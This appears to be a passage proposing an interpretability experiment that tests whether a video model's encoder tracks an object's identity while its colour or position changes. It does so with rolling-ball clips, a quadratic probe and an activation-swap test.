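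No published study seems to have probed a large video model for an object's identity while the object's appearance changes predictably. The closest work tracked points on objects or distinguished between balls that looked the same throughout. Studies of video generators have found that candles stop burning down while out of view, but this doesn't show whether the model would treat a shorter candle as the same one.

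A suitable experiment would need clips in which neither an object's final position nor its final appearance shows which object it is. For example, an orange ball could start on the left and a blue one on the right. They would roll towards each other and either pass or turn back, while either keeping their colours or gradually exchanging them.

| Paths | Colours | Last frame, left to right | Where the first orange ball ends up |
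|---|---|---|---|
| Turn back | stay the same | orange, blue | left |
| Pass | change over | orange, blue | right |
| Turn back | change over | blue, orange | left |
| Pass | stay the same | blue, orange | right |

The first two kinds of clip begin and end with the same pictures, but the orange ball on the left at the end is a different ball in each. Likewise, the blue ball on the left at the end of the last two kinds is a different ball in each. A quadratic probe could take one activation from a ball in the first frame and one from a ball in the last, and predict whether they belong to the same ball. If the encoder processed each frame separately, the probe would score 50%. A higher score would mean that the encoder had carried information about which ball was which through the middle of the clip.

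Training the probe on colour changes and testing it on shape changes would show whether it had found something more general than a rule about colour. The researchers could also make the colours change in a single frame, keeping the start and end of the clip the same. If the probe then failed, the model's representation of identity would resemble human object files, which an abrupt change can disrupt.

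Researchers could test whether the model uses this information by having one ball blink once a second until the two meet. After the balls separate, the researchers would swap the part of the activations that the probe reads for each ball. If the model's predictor relies on that part, it should predict the next blink on the other ball.
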